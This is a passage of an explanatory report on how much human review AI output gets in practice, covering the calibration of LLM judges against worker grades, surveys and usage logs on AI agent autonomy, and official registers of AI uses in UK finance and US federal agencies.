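Newer models have done better. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a December 2025 review that covers GPT-5.2, reports a win rate of 70.9% against professionals. Results for later models are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for its flagship model, does not include *GDPval* in its tables of test results. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 public tasks but gives models Elo ratings based on blind comparisons of their work, which show how models rank against each other but not how often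 their work is usable. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 4.8 first with a rating of 1890.

### When a language model does the grading

Each comparison in *GDPval* took experts over an hour on average, so Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an LLM judge, a language model that grades AI output in place of a person. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The judge is nearly as good as a person at choosing the better of two pieces of work, but this does not show that it can tell how many pieces are usable.

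Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested this with grades from the MIT survey, which they had helped to run. They illustrate the problem with a worker who has experience as a paralegal and an LLM judge. Both grade the same five AI-drafted case summaries:

| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | Summary D | Summary E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's grade | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
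| Judge's grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, so it would score perfectly on a test of ranking. But the worker would accept C, D and E without changes (an acceptance rate of 60%), while the judge would accept none. A law firm that relied on the judge would rewrite three summaries that were ready to send.

Lyu and Thompson compared 33 set-ups of LLM judges, which used different models and instructions, on 4,501 answers that workers had also graded. Workers accepted 61.1% of the answers. The median judge accepted 43.9%, and most judges were much closer to the workers than the strictest was. Claude Opus 4.7 was the strictest, accepting 3.0% of answers and grading 86% of them lower than the worker did. Llama 3.3 was the most lenient, accepting 97.9% because it gave almost every answer an 8. A firm would therefore conclude that people had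 to correct about 97% of answers if it used Claude Opus 4.7, but about 2% if it used Llama 3.3.

How well a judge ranked answers poorly predicted whether it would get the acceptance rate right. The median judge chose the worker's preferred answer in about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Two judges that ranked answers almost equally well differed by 4.4 points in their average grade. A judge can also have nearly the right average grade but the wrong acceptance rate. GPT-OSS-120B's grades averaged only 0.12 points above the workers', but more of them fell just above the cut-off, so it accepted 78.4% of answers.

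None of this shows that the workers were right. Only one worker graded each answer, and a strict judge may have noticed errors that the worker missed. Lyu and Thompson treat the workers' grades as the target because the acceptance rate is meant to describe what experienced people would accept.

A firm can use its own workers' grades to correct a judge's overall acceptance rate, but identifying the particular answers that need work is harder. When Lyu and Thompson adjusted the judges to predict acceptance, the overall rate came within 0.1 percentage points of the workers' rate. Using the workers' average as the prediction for every answer also came that close. Even after an adjustment to match the workers' average grade, the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual grades, a serious limitation for a firm that wants software to decide which outputs a person should read.

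### Why rankings of occupations are unreliable

An occupation's average grade also depends on which workers took part and which scenarios they saw. To measure this, Lyu and Thompson randomly split each occupation's workers in half and compared the two halves' average grades. If occupations really differed and the survey measured the differences well, an occupation with high grades in one half would usually have high grades in the other.

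Over 200 such divisions, the median correlation between the halves was only 0.049. Each half has fewer workers than the whole group, so the standard Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation upwards to estimate the reliability of the full average:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.049}{1 + 0.049} = 0.093$$

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between occupations are all chance, to 1, where a repeat of the survey with different workers and scenarios would reproduce them exactly. A reliability of 0.093 means that only about 9% of the variance in the occupation averages reflects lasting differences. A repeat could easily move an occupation from near the top of the ranking to the middle or below. Such a ranking is too unreliable to use for deciding that, for example, claims adjusters need a reviewer and underwriters don't.

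The small sample is part of the problem. Lyu and Thompson calculated the reliability from a test set of 901 workers in 307 occupations, about three per occupation. The full set of grades they drew on has about 13 workers per occupation. Using all of them would raise the reliability to roughly 0.3 by a more general version of the same formula, but that is still too low for a detailed ranking. *GDPval*'s public set has only five tasks per occupation, so it calls for similar caution.

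The grades were much more reliable for job families (0.731) than for individual tasks (0.065), because each job-family average draws on many more workers and tasks. The broad pattern in the MIT table, with legal, business and technical work below office support and the written side of manual trades, is therefore reasonably trustworthy. However, the grades are least reliable for individual tasks, which firms most need to know about.

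### Usable answers that still need a person

An acceptance rate shows how much AI output a firm would have to correct, but not how much it would have to read. If 80 of 100 answers are usable, a firm without a reliable way to flag the other 20 must read all 100 or let some bad answers through. In one of the scenarios Patwardhan and colleagues used to estimate the savings from AI, an expert reads every output, asks the model to try again if the work is poor, and does the task personally if it never succeeds. A higher acceptance rate reduces the time that expert spends rewriting, but not the time needed to read each output once.

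Whether a firm can use AI output without reading it depends on what happens if a bad answer gets through. Healthcare practitioners' tasks had a higher acceptance rate (64.9%) than those in arts, design and media (57.4%), but this doesn't mean a clinic needs less oversight than a design studio. A wrong dose can injure a patient, even if such errors are rare, which is more serious than a weak slogan that may only need rewriting.

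An answer can also need edits without being dangerous. In another of the MIT study's scenarios, a hotel manager needs a weekend staff rota that uses no more than 760 hours. In one answer, the AI wrote that the rota met the limit but gave no total, and the worker who graded it found it confusing and incomplete. The claim was true, since the shifts add up to 402 hours. By contrast, the incorrect restaurant bill was neat and easy to read, so a busy waiter might well hand it to the guests.

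The graders could have missed such errors too. They judged how a manager would see the answer, and a manager may be satisfied with a plausible answer that later turns out to be wrong. Some accepted answers may therefore contain the errors a firm would most want a reviewer to catch.

Other usable answers still need a person because a person must make the decision. Allianz's claims handlers in Australia would have to approve a payment even if the AI's summary of the claim deserved a 9.

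The MIT survey also asked workers how serious a failure would be in each task. Lyu and Thompson had two language models answer the same questions, and the models' answers matched the workers' much better on the seriousness of failure and other features of the task (correlations of 0.46 to 0.73) than on the quality of the AI output (0.17 at most). The comparison is rough because the questions used different scales, and both the models and the workers could be wrong about how serious a failure would be. Still, it suggests that a language model might help a firm more in identifying high-stakes tasks than in deciding which outputs are good enough to send.

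## How much human review AI agents get in practice

The grades in the MIT study show how often AI output needs correction, but not how much of it people check at work. Evidence on that comes from engineers who build AI agents and from the usage logs of a company that supplies the models. This evidence shows what people do, not what they think is necessary, and a firm may check more or less than it needs to.

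### What the builders of agents reported

*Measuring Agents in Production* surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems between April and November 2025. The main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% relied on human evaluation.

Every question was optional, so both percentages come from far fewer than 86 systems. Sixty people answered the question about steps and 31 answered the one about evaluation, so the percentages represent 41 and 23 systems. Even with random samples of this size, the margins of error would be about plus or minus 12 and 15 percentage points. The team recruited through events for agent developers, an online course and professional networks, so the respondents may differ from other agent developers.

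Neither figure shows that a person approved the agent's output. The question about steps was how many an agent could take "until user input is required", and that input may be the next request. An agent for employees might search two documents, answer a question about holiday pay and wait. It would count among the 68% even if nobody checked the answer. Some teams also limited the number of steps to get faster responses.

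On the evaluation question, builders could tick every method that gave them confidence in the quality of the output. The human methods included expert review and checking citations by hand, but also crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. A firm that paid testers for a week before launch could therefore tick a human method even if nobody had read the agent's output since. Builders were not asked which method mattered most, although the paper's abstract says that teams "depend primarily on human evaluation". About half (52%) used models to check the output, for example as LLM judges.

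The survey cannot show whether banks review agents more closely than hospitals do. Its systems cover 26 domains, 16 of which, including construction and travel, came up only once. Finance and banking accounted for 44% of the systems whose builders named a domain, but a system could belong to several domains. Split by domain, the survey's 31 answers about evaluation would leave most domains with only one or two systems each.

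### Approving fixes and routing doubtful cases

The interviews describe the human's role in more detail. One agent diagnoses faults in a company's online services. It can read data from the live system but cannot change anything, so it writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Engineers also carry out another agent's recommendations themselves. Six of the 20 teams restricted their agents to read-only access.

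These systems need a human because of how the firm built the agent. If the software can't make a repair, someone has to make it, even if every repair the agent proposes is right. The engineers' approval is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent is wrong, though it does suggest that the firm considers a bad repair too harmful to risk.

Another team built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. An LLM judge then scores how confident it is in each response. Experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The team behind an assistant for cloud engineers uses the same review process.

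The random sample matters because an LLM judge can give a wrong answer a high score. If experts read only the low-scoring responses, the team might not find out about mistakes in the others until a mistake had delayed somebody's treatment.

At the other extreme, an agent that updates code for new versions of Spark, a data-processing program, chooses its own steps. It works in a copy of the live system, and its changes go into the real code only after they pass automated tests. It was the only one of the 20 agents with this much freedom. The insurance agent has no such tests, and its team may learn of an error only from a financial loss or a delayed approval. How much human review these two systems get depends at least partly on how easily software can check their work.

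Agent builders seem to worry more about quality than accountability. When 29 of them ranked what mattered most for developing and deploying their agents, 38% put technical performance, including reliability, first, while 17% put compliance and user trust first and 3% put transparency and governance first. But most respondents who gave their role were technical staff, and a firm's lawyers might have ranked these differently.

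### How usage logs classify an agent's actions

Usage logs cover far more activity than a survey can. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) on its own records. Many businesses connect their software to Claude through an interface called an API. When Claude acts as an agent, it makes tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one from its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far.

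About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Anthropic describes this as "human in the loop", but its definition doesn't require a person to approve each output. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

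Anthropic studied its own customers and used its own model, Claude, as the classifier. When Anthropic checked some classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For example, a message written by a person might only be material for the agent to moderate. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. However, the logs don't include review that happens later in a customer's own systems, such as when a manager reads a draft before sending it, so the true share could be above or below 73%.

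The 0.8% figure is the share of actions that are irreversible, which can be much lower than the share of jobs that include one. If an agent takes 125 actions to process each customer refund, and only the last one, sending the money, is irreversible, then 0.8% of its actions are irreversible but every job includes one. A firm that wants to review irreversible actions needs to know how many jobs include them.

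Claude also rated each action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Autonomy is low when an agent follows explicit instructions and high when it operates independently. Anthropic grouped similar actions and published some of the groups with the highest averages for either risk or autonomy, including these:

| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
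| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

An agent can reasonably send meeting reminders by itself because a mistake would do little harm. Cryptocurrency trading has a surprisingly low risk score, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions but not precise. Because these groups are extremes, they don't show how risk and autonomy are generally related.

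The logs also cannot be used to rank industries by how much human review their agents get. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, no other field had more than a few per cent, and the 73% figure combines all fields. Each tool call is also counted separately, so an agent that edits a hundred files has a hundred times the weight of one that makes a single loan decision.

### Less involvement in complex work

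People were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of those for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Rost and Stephany's German managers said they wanted the reverse, with slightly more review for complex work. The pattern is also in tension with the view of Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight "that much more valuable".

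Anthropic offers two explanations for the lower figure. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Neither explanation implies that complex work needs less oversight. A person who stops approving each step may read the finished program carefully instead, or not read it at all, and a record of individual tool calls often cannot show which.

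Anthropic can follow entire sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, a user must approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

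Anthropic interprets this as a shift from a human in the loop, where beginners approve each action before it happens, to a human on the loop, where experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but the experienced users may also differ from the beginners in who they are and what work they do. The approval data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day.

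Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than a mistake. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic examined, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. So the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could reflect closer monitoring, harder tasks or less patience.

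Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the amount of human involvement in the logs depends partly on the developer's choices, and the firm using the agent may never have decided how much oversight the task needs.

Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. In its data, experienced users approve fewer actions individually, but the data don't measure whether more mistakes got through as a result. Anthropic also acknowledges that programming is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run and test the code. Checking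 an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

### Delegation by type of output

The Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a wider range of work. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to identify what each conversation produced, such as a translation, a presentation or an app, and rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5. Claude's autonomy was lowest for calculations, translations and answers to questions, and among the highest for apps, websites, games and presentations.

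Autonomy here means how much of the decision-making a user leaves to Claude, not how much of the task Claude does. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) cites translation as an example of the difference. A user who asks Claude to translate a contract hands over nearly all the writing, but the original text determines most of what the translation should say. Someone who asks for a website leaves the layout, the wording and much else to Claude.

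Anthropic classifies conversations as automated or augmented. In an automated conversation, the user gives an instruction and lets Claude complete the task, perhaps with a few corrections. In an augmented one, the user works on the task with Claude, asks for feedback or learns something. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business uses through the API as automated, compared with about half of conversations on its Claude.ai website. In its next report, Anthropic found that augmentation had risen to just over half on the website, while automation still dominated API use.

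These categories describe how the work was done, not whether anyone checked it. The request to translate a contract counts as automated even if a lawyer then compares every clause with the original, and a long conversation counts as augmented even if the user emails the final answer without reading it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 77% of business uses lack human review.

The choice of product also affects how much people delegate. For 26 of 31 types of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had one human prompt. The requests were similar, so the posts written in Claude Code probably didn't need less editing.

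The average gap in autonomy was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from users delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code, rather than using the products for different things. Better models don't fully explain the gap, since Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model families.

People stayed more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid third. Users may have taken more care because mistakes in this work have more serious consequences, but longer documents and more complicated requests would also make conversations longer.

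### Why firms review more or less than they need

Some review continues because employees are used to it or worry about what will happen if it stops. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the business publication Inc. Russia, one of these companies had expected AI to let it avoid 90% of its planned hiring of case processors. But staff still spent more than ten minutes checking some cases, although two minutes were now enough. If that estimate is right, at least four-fifths of the checking time on those cases was unnecessary. Staff who feared for their jobs had a reason to work slowly, but they may also have known about errors that a two-minute check would miss.

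Firms may also have people review agents' work because they lack other ways to check it. Seven of the 20 teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* relied on expert review while they built tests for their agents. Once those tests work, the firms may need fewer reviewers even if the agents don't become more accurate. The amount of review in these cases depends on how good the firm's tests are as well as how hard the task is.

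Liability can keep a reviewer in place even when the output is good, as with the claims handlers who approve small payments in Allianz's Australian system. But it seldom came up as an obstacle in Anthropic's interviews. Inc. Russia reports 49 mentions of the volume of output people had to check and 42 of expert review and testing, but only four of limits imposed by regulators. That count may understate how often the law matters, because a firm that has always had a person sign off its decisions may not think of a legal requirement to do so as an obstacle.

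People who review little of their agents' work may simply lack the time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. By August 2026, agents working interactively with employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. The agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most companies, but any firm whose agents produce more than its staff can read will have to leave some output unread, even if that is risky.

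How much people delegate to AI may also depend on what they believe it can do. Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's AI usage to their survey answers and found that those who delegated more also thought AI could do more of their work unaided. They may have learned this from experience, or they may have delegated because they already believed it. About 30% of the respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of American jobs, so the result may not hold for other workers.

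Studies of current users also miss the companies that gave up on AI. *Working with AI* left out those that had tried Claude and stopped, as TechRadar notes in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*. Inc. Russia reports that checking the output cancelled out the time saved in 5% of the roughly 300 uses covered in the interviews. That share might have been higher if the study had included the companies that stopped, since some may have quit because checking took too long.

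An industry average is therefore hard to interpret. If one insurer reads every letter out of habit and another reads none because its staff are overloaded, the average review rate is 50%, although neither insurer reads half its letters or has shown that it should. A large survey of firms in each industry could establish how much output people read, and regulators' counts of automated decisions in finance and government provide part of this information. But even a perfect count would be hard to interpret without records of what reviewers changed and what went wrong when nobody checked.

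The insurance-approval team already has part of such a record, because its experts check a random sample of the responses that the LLM judge scored highly. If the experts often have to correct these responses, the team is reviewing too few of them. The team may be reviewing too many low-scoring responses if the experts almost never change them, provided that the experts notice mistakes.

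## Official registers and surveys of AI uses in finance and government

Regulators can ask an organisation directly what its AI systems are for and who makes the final decision. Britain's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), have surveyed banks, insurers and other financial firms about AI four times since 2019. US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year.

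Both exercises count use cases, so they are closer than job or industry averages to the level at which a firm decides about oversight. But each organisation describes its own uses, decides how many it has and rates their importance or risk.

### How organisations report their uses

The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to submit its list of AI use cases by 22 December 2025. It defines a use case as "the specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies must include systems they are still developing and those they have stopped using since the previous list, so the total is larger than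 the number of systems in use.

A simpler rule applies to 20 common uses of commercial software, such as writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code. An agency only has to confirm that it has these uses, and it can report each one once even if many offices use it, unless the use is high-impact. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* has separate files of individual and consolidated uses for 2025, but only individual ones for 2024. Thousands of civil servants may draft letters with a chatbot without adding an entry to the main list, so the inventory has little information about the kind of written work that the MIT study graded.

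Agencies also leave out AI in national security systems and most AI used for research. They can withhold other uses from the public version if the law protects the information, but not to avoid embarrassment.

For each individual use, the agency answers questions about its purpose, its outputs, its stage of development and whether it is high-impact. For a high-impact use that is fully deployed, the agency answers nine more questions, including whether it has tested the system and whether people can appeal the outcome. No question covers whether a person approves each output or how often reviewers change one.

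Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, describes the latest survey of British firms as voluntary. Firms that are proud of their AI may be more willing to answer than firms that have little of it or control it badly.

### Automated decisions in British finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of its third survey, to which 118 firms responded, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurance firms and 18 international banks. The firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In a semi-autonomous use, the system makes a range of decisions by itself but passes critical or ambiguous ones to a person. Allianz's automated claims processing works in a similar way.

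The share of semi-autonomous uses is less clear. The report says that 55% of uses had some automation, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous". Taken literally, this means 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all uses, but the 24% could also be a share of all uses, like the 2% for fully autonomous ones. The accompanying chart adds to the confusion by labelling the figures as percentages of firms.

Neither reading gives the share of uses that need oversight. The 45% of uses without automated decisions could include a program that forecasts how many borrowers will default. If managers rely on a bad forecast, the bank may lend too much, even though the program made no lending decisions. The 2% figure also doesn't mean that people review every decision in the other 98% of uses, because semi-autonomous systems pass only some of their decisions to people.

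The shares also depend heavily on the largest banks. The median firm had nine uses and expected to more than double that number within three years, while the median was 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international ones. Each of these banks counts for four or five times as much as the typical respondent when a survey adds up uses, so an insurer can't assume that the figures for all uses describe insurance.

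### Which uses firms consider material

Firms rated 16% of their uses as high in materiality, 22% as medium and 62% as low. High-materiality uses were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance. Operations and IT had the most low- and medium-materiality uses.

Materiality means how much a use of AI matters, mainly to the firm. The Bank of England suggested measuring it by the money involved, the number of customers affected, the system's importance to business decisions and the possible effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. Wrongly refusing a claim for a burnt-out house would barely affect a large insurer's accounts. The insurer could therefore reasonably give a low materiality rating to a system that handles few such claims, even though a person should check the system's refusals.

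A high materiality rating doesn't necessarily mean that a person should check every output. Software that prices car insurance for a million drivers is highly material, but a clerk reviewing one quote at a time would struggle to notice that all the prices were 3% too low. An analyst comparing the year's premiums with the year's claims would be more likely to notice. The ratings can help a firm decide which systems need attention, but not what kind of checking they need.

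Firms gave high ratings to a smaller share (12%) of their foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar tools. These models made up 17% of uses at the time. The lower share of high ratings may reflect what firms used the models for, such as internal office work, rather than how reliable they were.

### AI agents in the 2026 survey

The supervisors published the fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, but only 105 completed the full version with detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. They reported four levels of autonomy:

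| What the agents do | Firms with such agents |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

The percentages add up to 150% because one firm can have several kinds of agent. The last row represents about two firms. It is a share of firms, so it can't be compared directly with the 2% of uses that were fully autonomous in 2024. A bank with one broadly autonomous agent among 300 systems counts the same as a bank whose systems are all broadly autonomous.

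The 2% figure probably understates how many firms let agents act without individual approval, because agents in the second row can do so too. For example, an agent might freeze a bank card whenever three payments in an hour look suspicious, without an employee approving each freeze. The firm would count this as acting within predefined rules, although a customer left abroad without a card might see little difference between that and full autonomy.

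Firms were more cautious about tasks that affect customers or move money. Only 16% used agents to communicate automatically with customers, or 34% including planned uses. No more than 9% used or planned to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. This is consistent with a need for oversight for safety and accountability, but firms may also have held back because the agents weren't accurate enough or were hard to connect to old payment systems.

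Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) says that many firms reported human approval and reviews before deployment, while fewer monitored their systems afterwards. According to DIGIT, around half of firms use ongoing monitoring and around half carry out periodic reviews. A firm that only tests a system before deployment can miss faults that appear when a supplier later updates the model.

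Third-party systems made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of the highly material ones. According to Lewis Silkin, firms relied on deep technical understanding for 77% of internal systems but only 24% of third-party systems, though these figures may be shares of firms rather than systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, for highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. A claims handler can spot a wrong payment without knowing how the model works, but an insurer that doesn't understand the model will find it harder to tell the handler which mistakes to look for.

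A survey form also can't be used to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. A week before the survey results came out, the FCA published guidance asking firms for meaningful oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise (National Law Review, *AI in UK Financial Services*, 2026). The FCA had found that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve their AI uses, and that some set up clear governance only after deployment, which left staff without a clear way to raise problems.

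The 2026 results depend even more visibly on a few large firms. The top ten respondents accounted for 43% of reported systems and 62% of highly material ones. If these are the same ten firms, they gave a high rating to their systems about 2.2 times as often as the other firms did:

$$\frac{0.62 / 0.43}{0.38 / 0.57} \approx 2.2$$

Large banks may use AI for more important work, have stricter risk departments, or count one important system as several. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe only the firms that took part, and that changes in the questions and respondents make comparisons with 2024 difficult.

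Surveys not run by supervisors have similar limits. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, four in five firms in its global survey were deploying AI at some level. That figure would count a firm with one chatbot the same as a firm that automates its lending.

### High-impact uses in the US government

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 individual AI uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies and a 105% increase from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and a 69% increase, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. The growth figures probably differ because they are based on different versions of the 2024 list. GovExec's 56 agencies may also include some that submitted a return listing no individual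 uses.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told the news site FedScoop that the inventory's growth reflected better reporting, new uses of AI, and NASA's list, which had grown dramatically.

Under OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, an AI use is high-impact if the AI's output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The previous administration's test was broader. In 2024, agencies had to flag uses affecting people's rights or safety if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact under the new test, or 12.3% of the total, compared with 351 flagged uses, or 16.5%, under the old one.

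Brookings found 32 AI uses that agencies had downgraded from the class that requires extra safeguards, including some that help FBI field offices triage threats. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. For example, if a program ranks tips about possible crimes and an investigator reads the top ones first, the ranking significantly influences which tips get attention, but the agency can argue that the investigator's own judgement is the principal basis for opening a case. Involving a person may thus exempt a system from the extra safeguards, even if the person usually follows its advice.

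The new test doesn't seem to explain most of the fall from 16.5% to 12.3%. More than 1,000 uses can be matched between the two years by agency and name, and 85% of those previously flagged kept a high-impact label. Eight uses not previously flagged gained the label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis. If the 32 downgraded uses had kept their label, the 2025 share would have been 13.2%. Most of the remaining fall probably came from new uses that agencies didn't consider high-impact, although nobody can trace the uses whose names changed.

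Large agencies, those with more than 15,000 staff, reported 76% of all uses, an average of 211 each. Small agencies averaged five. Brookings also gives the main purposes at several agencies:

| Agency | Purpose | Uses | Share of the agency's uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Law enforcement | 170 | 54% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Health and medical services | 166 | 45% |
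| Department of Health and Human Services | Health and medical services | 89 | 20% |
| Department of Homeland Security | Law enforcement | 86 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | Service delivery and benefits | 17 | 52% |

These figures cover all uses, so they show where agencies apply AI to sensitive work but not where the high-impact uses are. Health services, for example, includes both a system that predicts how many hospital beds will be free and one that suggests a diagnosis. The Social Security Administration's low count of 17 uses also doesn't mean it needs little oversight, because one system that helps decide benefit claims could affect more people than a hundred small programs elsewhere.

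FedScoop reports that agencies vary substantially in how many high-impact uses they disclose. Agencies do different work, but they may also interpret "principal basis" differently. OMB leaves the classification to each agency, whereas the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses.

### Safeguards and missing answers

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum risk management practices for high-impact uses. Agencies must report on these practices in the inventory, saying whether they train a system's operators to interpret and act on its output, whether they monitor the system for harm, whether it has a fail-safe that limits significant harm, and whether people affected by an outcome can appeal.

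A system can have a fail-safe and an appeal process without having a human in the loop. The fail-safe could be software that shuts the system down, and an appeal usually comes after a decision has taken effect. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it.

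More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings. The public therefore can't check whether most of them had the full set of safeguards. The figure includes uses with only one missing answer, so it doesn't show how many had no safeguards.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent online tally, reports that for each of the main safeguards, roughly seven in ten agencies stated nothing. It apparently found only 16 systems with an appeal process. It treats an empty field as "not stated" rather than as evidence that the safeguard is missing. Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. Agencies have to answer these questions only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so an agency with none would have nothing to report. Nearly 60% of all uses with a known stage were still in development or pilots.

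Earlier inventories also had missing entries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined inventories from 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to add required information and make their data match the guidance. Even a completed form doesn't prove good oversight, because an agency could truthfully say that it trains its operators even if the training is a ten-minute video.

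### One system counted once or five times

Agencies that use the same technology can honestly report very different shares of high-impact uses. For example, two hypothetical benefits agencies each have 19 AI uses, three of them high-impact. Both then install the same software for disability claims, which sorts incoming documents, copies details into a database, translates letters, summarises medical records and recommends whether to pay. An official makes the decision but relies mainly on the recommendation.

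The first agency reports one new use, "processing disability claims", and classifies it as high-impact. The second reports five, one for each function, and classifies only the recommendation as high-impact. If the second agency instead reported the whole system once for each of its five regional offices, all five entries would be high-impact. With $k$ new entries, of which $m$ are high-impact, the share is:

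$$\frac{3 + m}{19 + k}$$

| How the agency counts the software | Total uses | High-impact uses | High-impact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 20 | 4 | 20.0% |
| Once per function | 24 | 4 | 16.7% |
| Once per regional office | 24 | 8 | 33.3% |

The highest share is twice the lowest, although the software and the officials' work are the same in every row. Any of these counts could reasonably fit OMB's phrase "specific scenario". OMB's guidance lets agencies combine offices for the 20 common commercial uses, but has no such rule for uses they report individually.

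Counting AI uses by function can also hide a risk. If the software omits a diagnosis from its summary of someone's medical records, it may wrongly recommend refusing the claim. The second agency's list would label the summary an ordinary use, so an official who used the list to decide what to check might never open the original records.

Companies must also choose what to count as one use. Allianz could count its Australian food-spoilage system as one use or count each of its seven agents separately. Its worldwide total of more than 900 uses is hard to compare with the median of 49 at large international banks in the 2024 British survey, because the survey covered only the banks' UK operations and Allianz may also divide its systems more finely.

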